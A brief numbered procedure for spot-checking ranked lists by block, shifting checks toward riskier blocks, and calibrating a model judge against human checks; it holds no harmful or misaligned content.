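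1. Begin with two random checks per block in each list, and continue until there are about 100 per block.
2. Draw a separate curve for each list length and type of topic. If the curves are level, keep checking at random.
3. If they fall, move most of the checks to the riskier blocks, but keep about a quarter of them random across the whole list. Record every item's probability of selection.
4. Have a model judge all the items if its verdicts agree well with the human checks, and correct its average separately in each block.
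5. Go back to equal checks in every block whenever the model, the request or the subject changes.
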